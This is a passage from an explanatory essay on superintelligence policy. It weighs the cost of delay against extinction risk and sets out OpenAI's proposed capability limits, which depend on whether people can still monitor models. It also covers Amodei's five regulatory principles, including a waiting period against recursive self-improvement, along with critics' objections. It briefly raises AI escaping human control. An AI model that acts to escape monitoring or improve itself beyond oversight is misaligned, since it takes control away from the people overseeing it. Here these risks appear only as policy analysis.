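The result depends on counting only people who are already alive. If the 10^17 future lives in Kent's calculation count too, even a small increase in the chance of extinction outweighs the extra years. The result also assumes that superintelligence would come close to ending ageing and that its benefits would reach most people. People still die of malaria when those deaths could be prevented, which gives some reason to doubt the second assumption.

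The 97% figure also comes from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas the statement's signatories propose to wait. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If P is 20% today, a one-year delay would benefit people now alive, on average, if it lowered P below about 19.4%. The delay might plausibly do that if safety research succeeded, but not if nobody learned anything. Bostrom concludes that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly towards very capable AI and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

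These models therefore show that lives would be lost under a prohibition, and that more would be lost the longer the conditions for lifting it remained unmet, but they don't show that the present pace is right.

### OpenAI's limits and Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals that fall between the statement's prohibition and the current rules.

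OpenAI's proposal, which includes the thresholds based partly on perplexity, would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. OpenAI reasoned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Passing the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor the model. OpenAI said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

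This proposal accepts part of the statement's reasoning, because a developer that couldn't show adequate safeguards would have to stop at the threshold. But work below the threshold would continue, and nobody knows how close that work is to a dangerous system. Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, OpenAI's limit could be almost as strict as a prohibition or have no effect.

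Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a zero target, writing that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not.

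He proposed five principles for a federal law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in more detail:

- **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** A government agency or approved outsiders would test models, and officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable.
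- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- **A waiting period.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Standards that rise with capability.** Officials could block a model that reached a given level of ability without matching safeguards.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little or no human involvement. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares it to a control rod in a reactor. If superintelligence were ten generations of models away, the proposed wait would add 600 to 900 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would add 140 days. Either wait helps only if researchers use it to find problems and someone can extend it when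 they do.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm from their carelessness even if they follow the federal rules. Liability could deter smaller failures, but a company could not pay damages after human extinction.

The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of Amodei's plan but objects that Amodei asserts, without argument, that developers can build AI safely. He also asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, which would separate the worry about authoritarian states from the other two reasons. He doubts that risk reports and audits will have much effect unless someone can judge a report inadequate and act on it. Amodei's plan gives officials the power to act but, like existing laws and company frameworks, sets no numerical threshold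 for "unacceptable".

Congress would have to pass the plan before officials had any of these powers. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and have shown interest in AI legislation, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have met with "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic.
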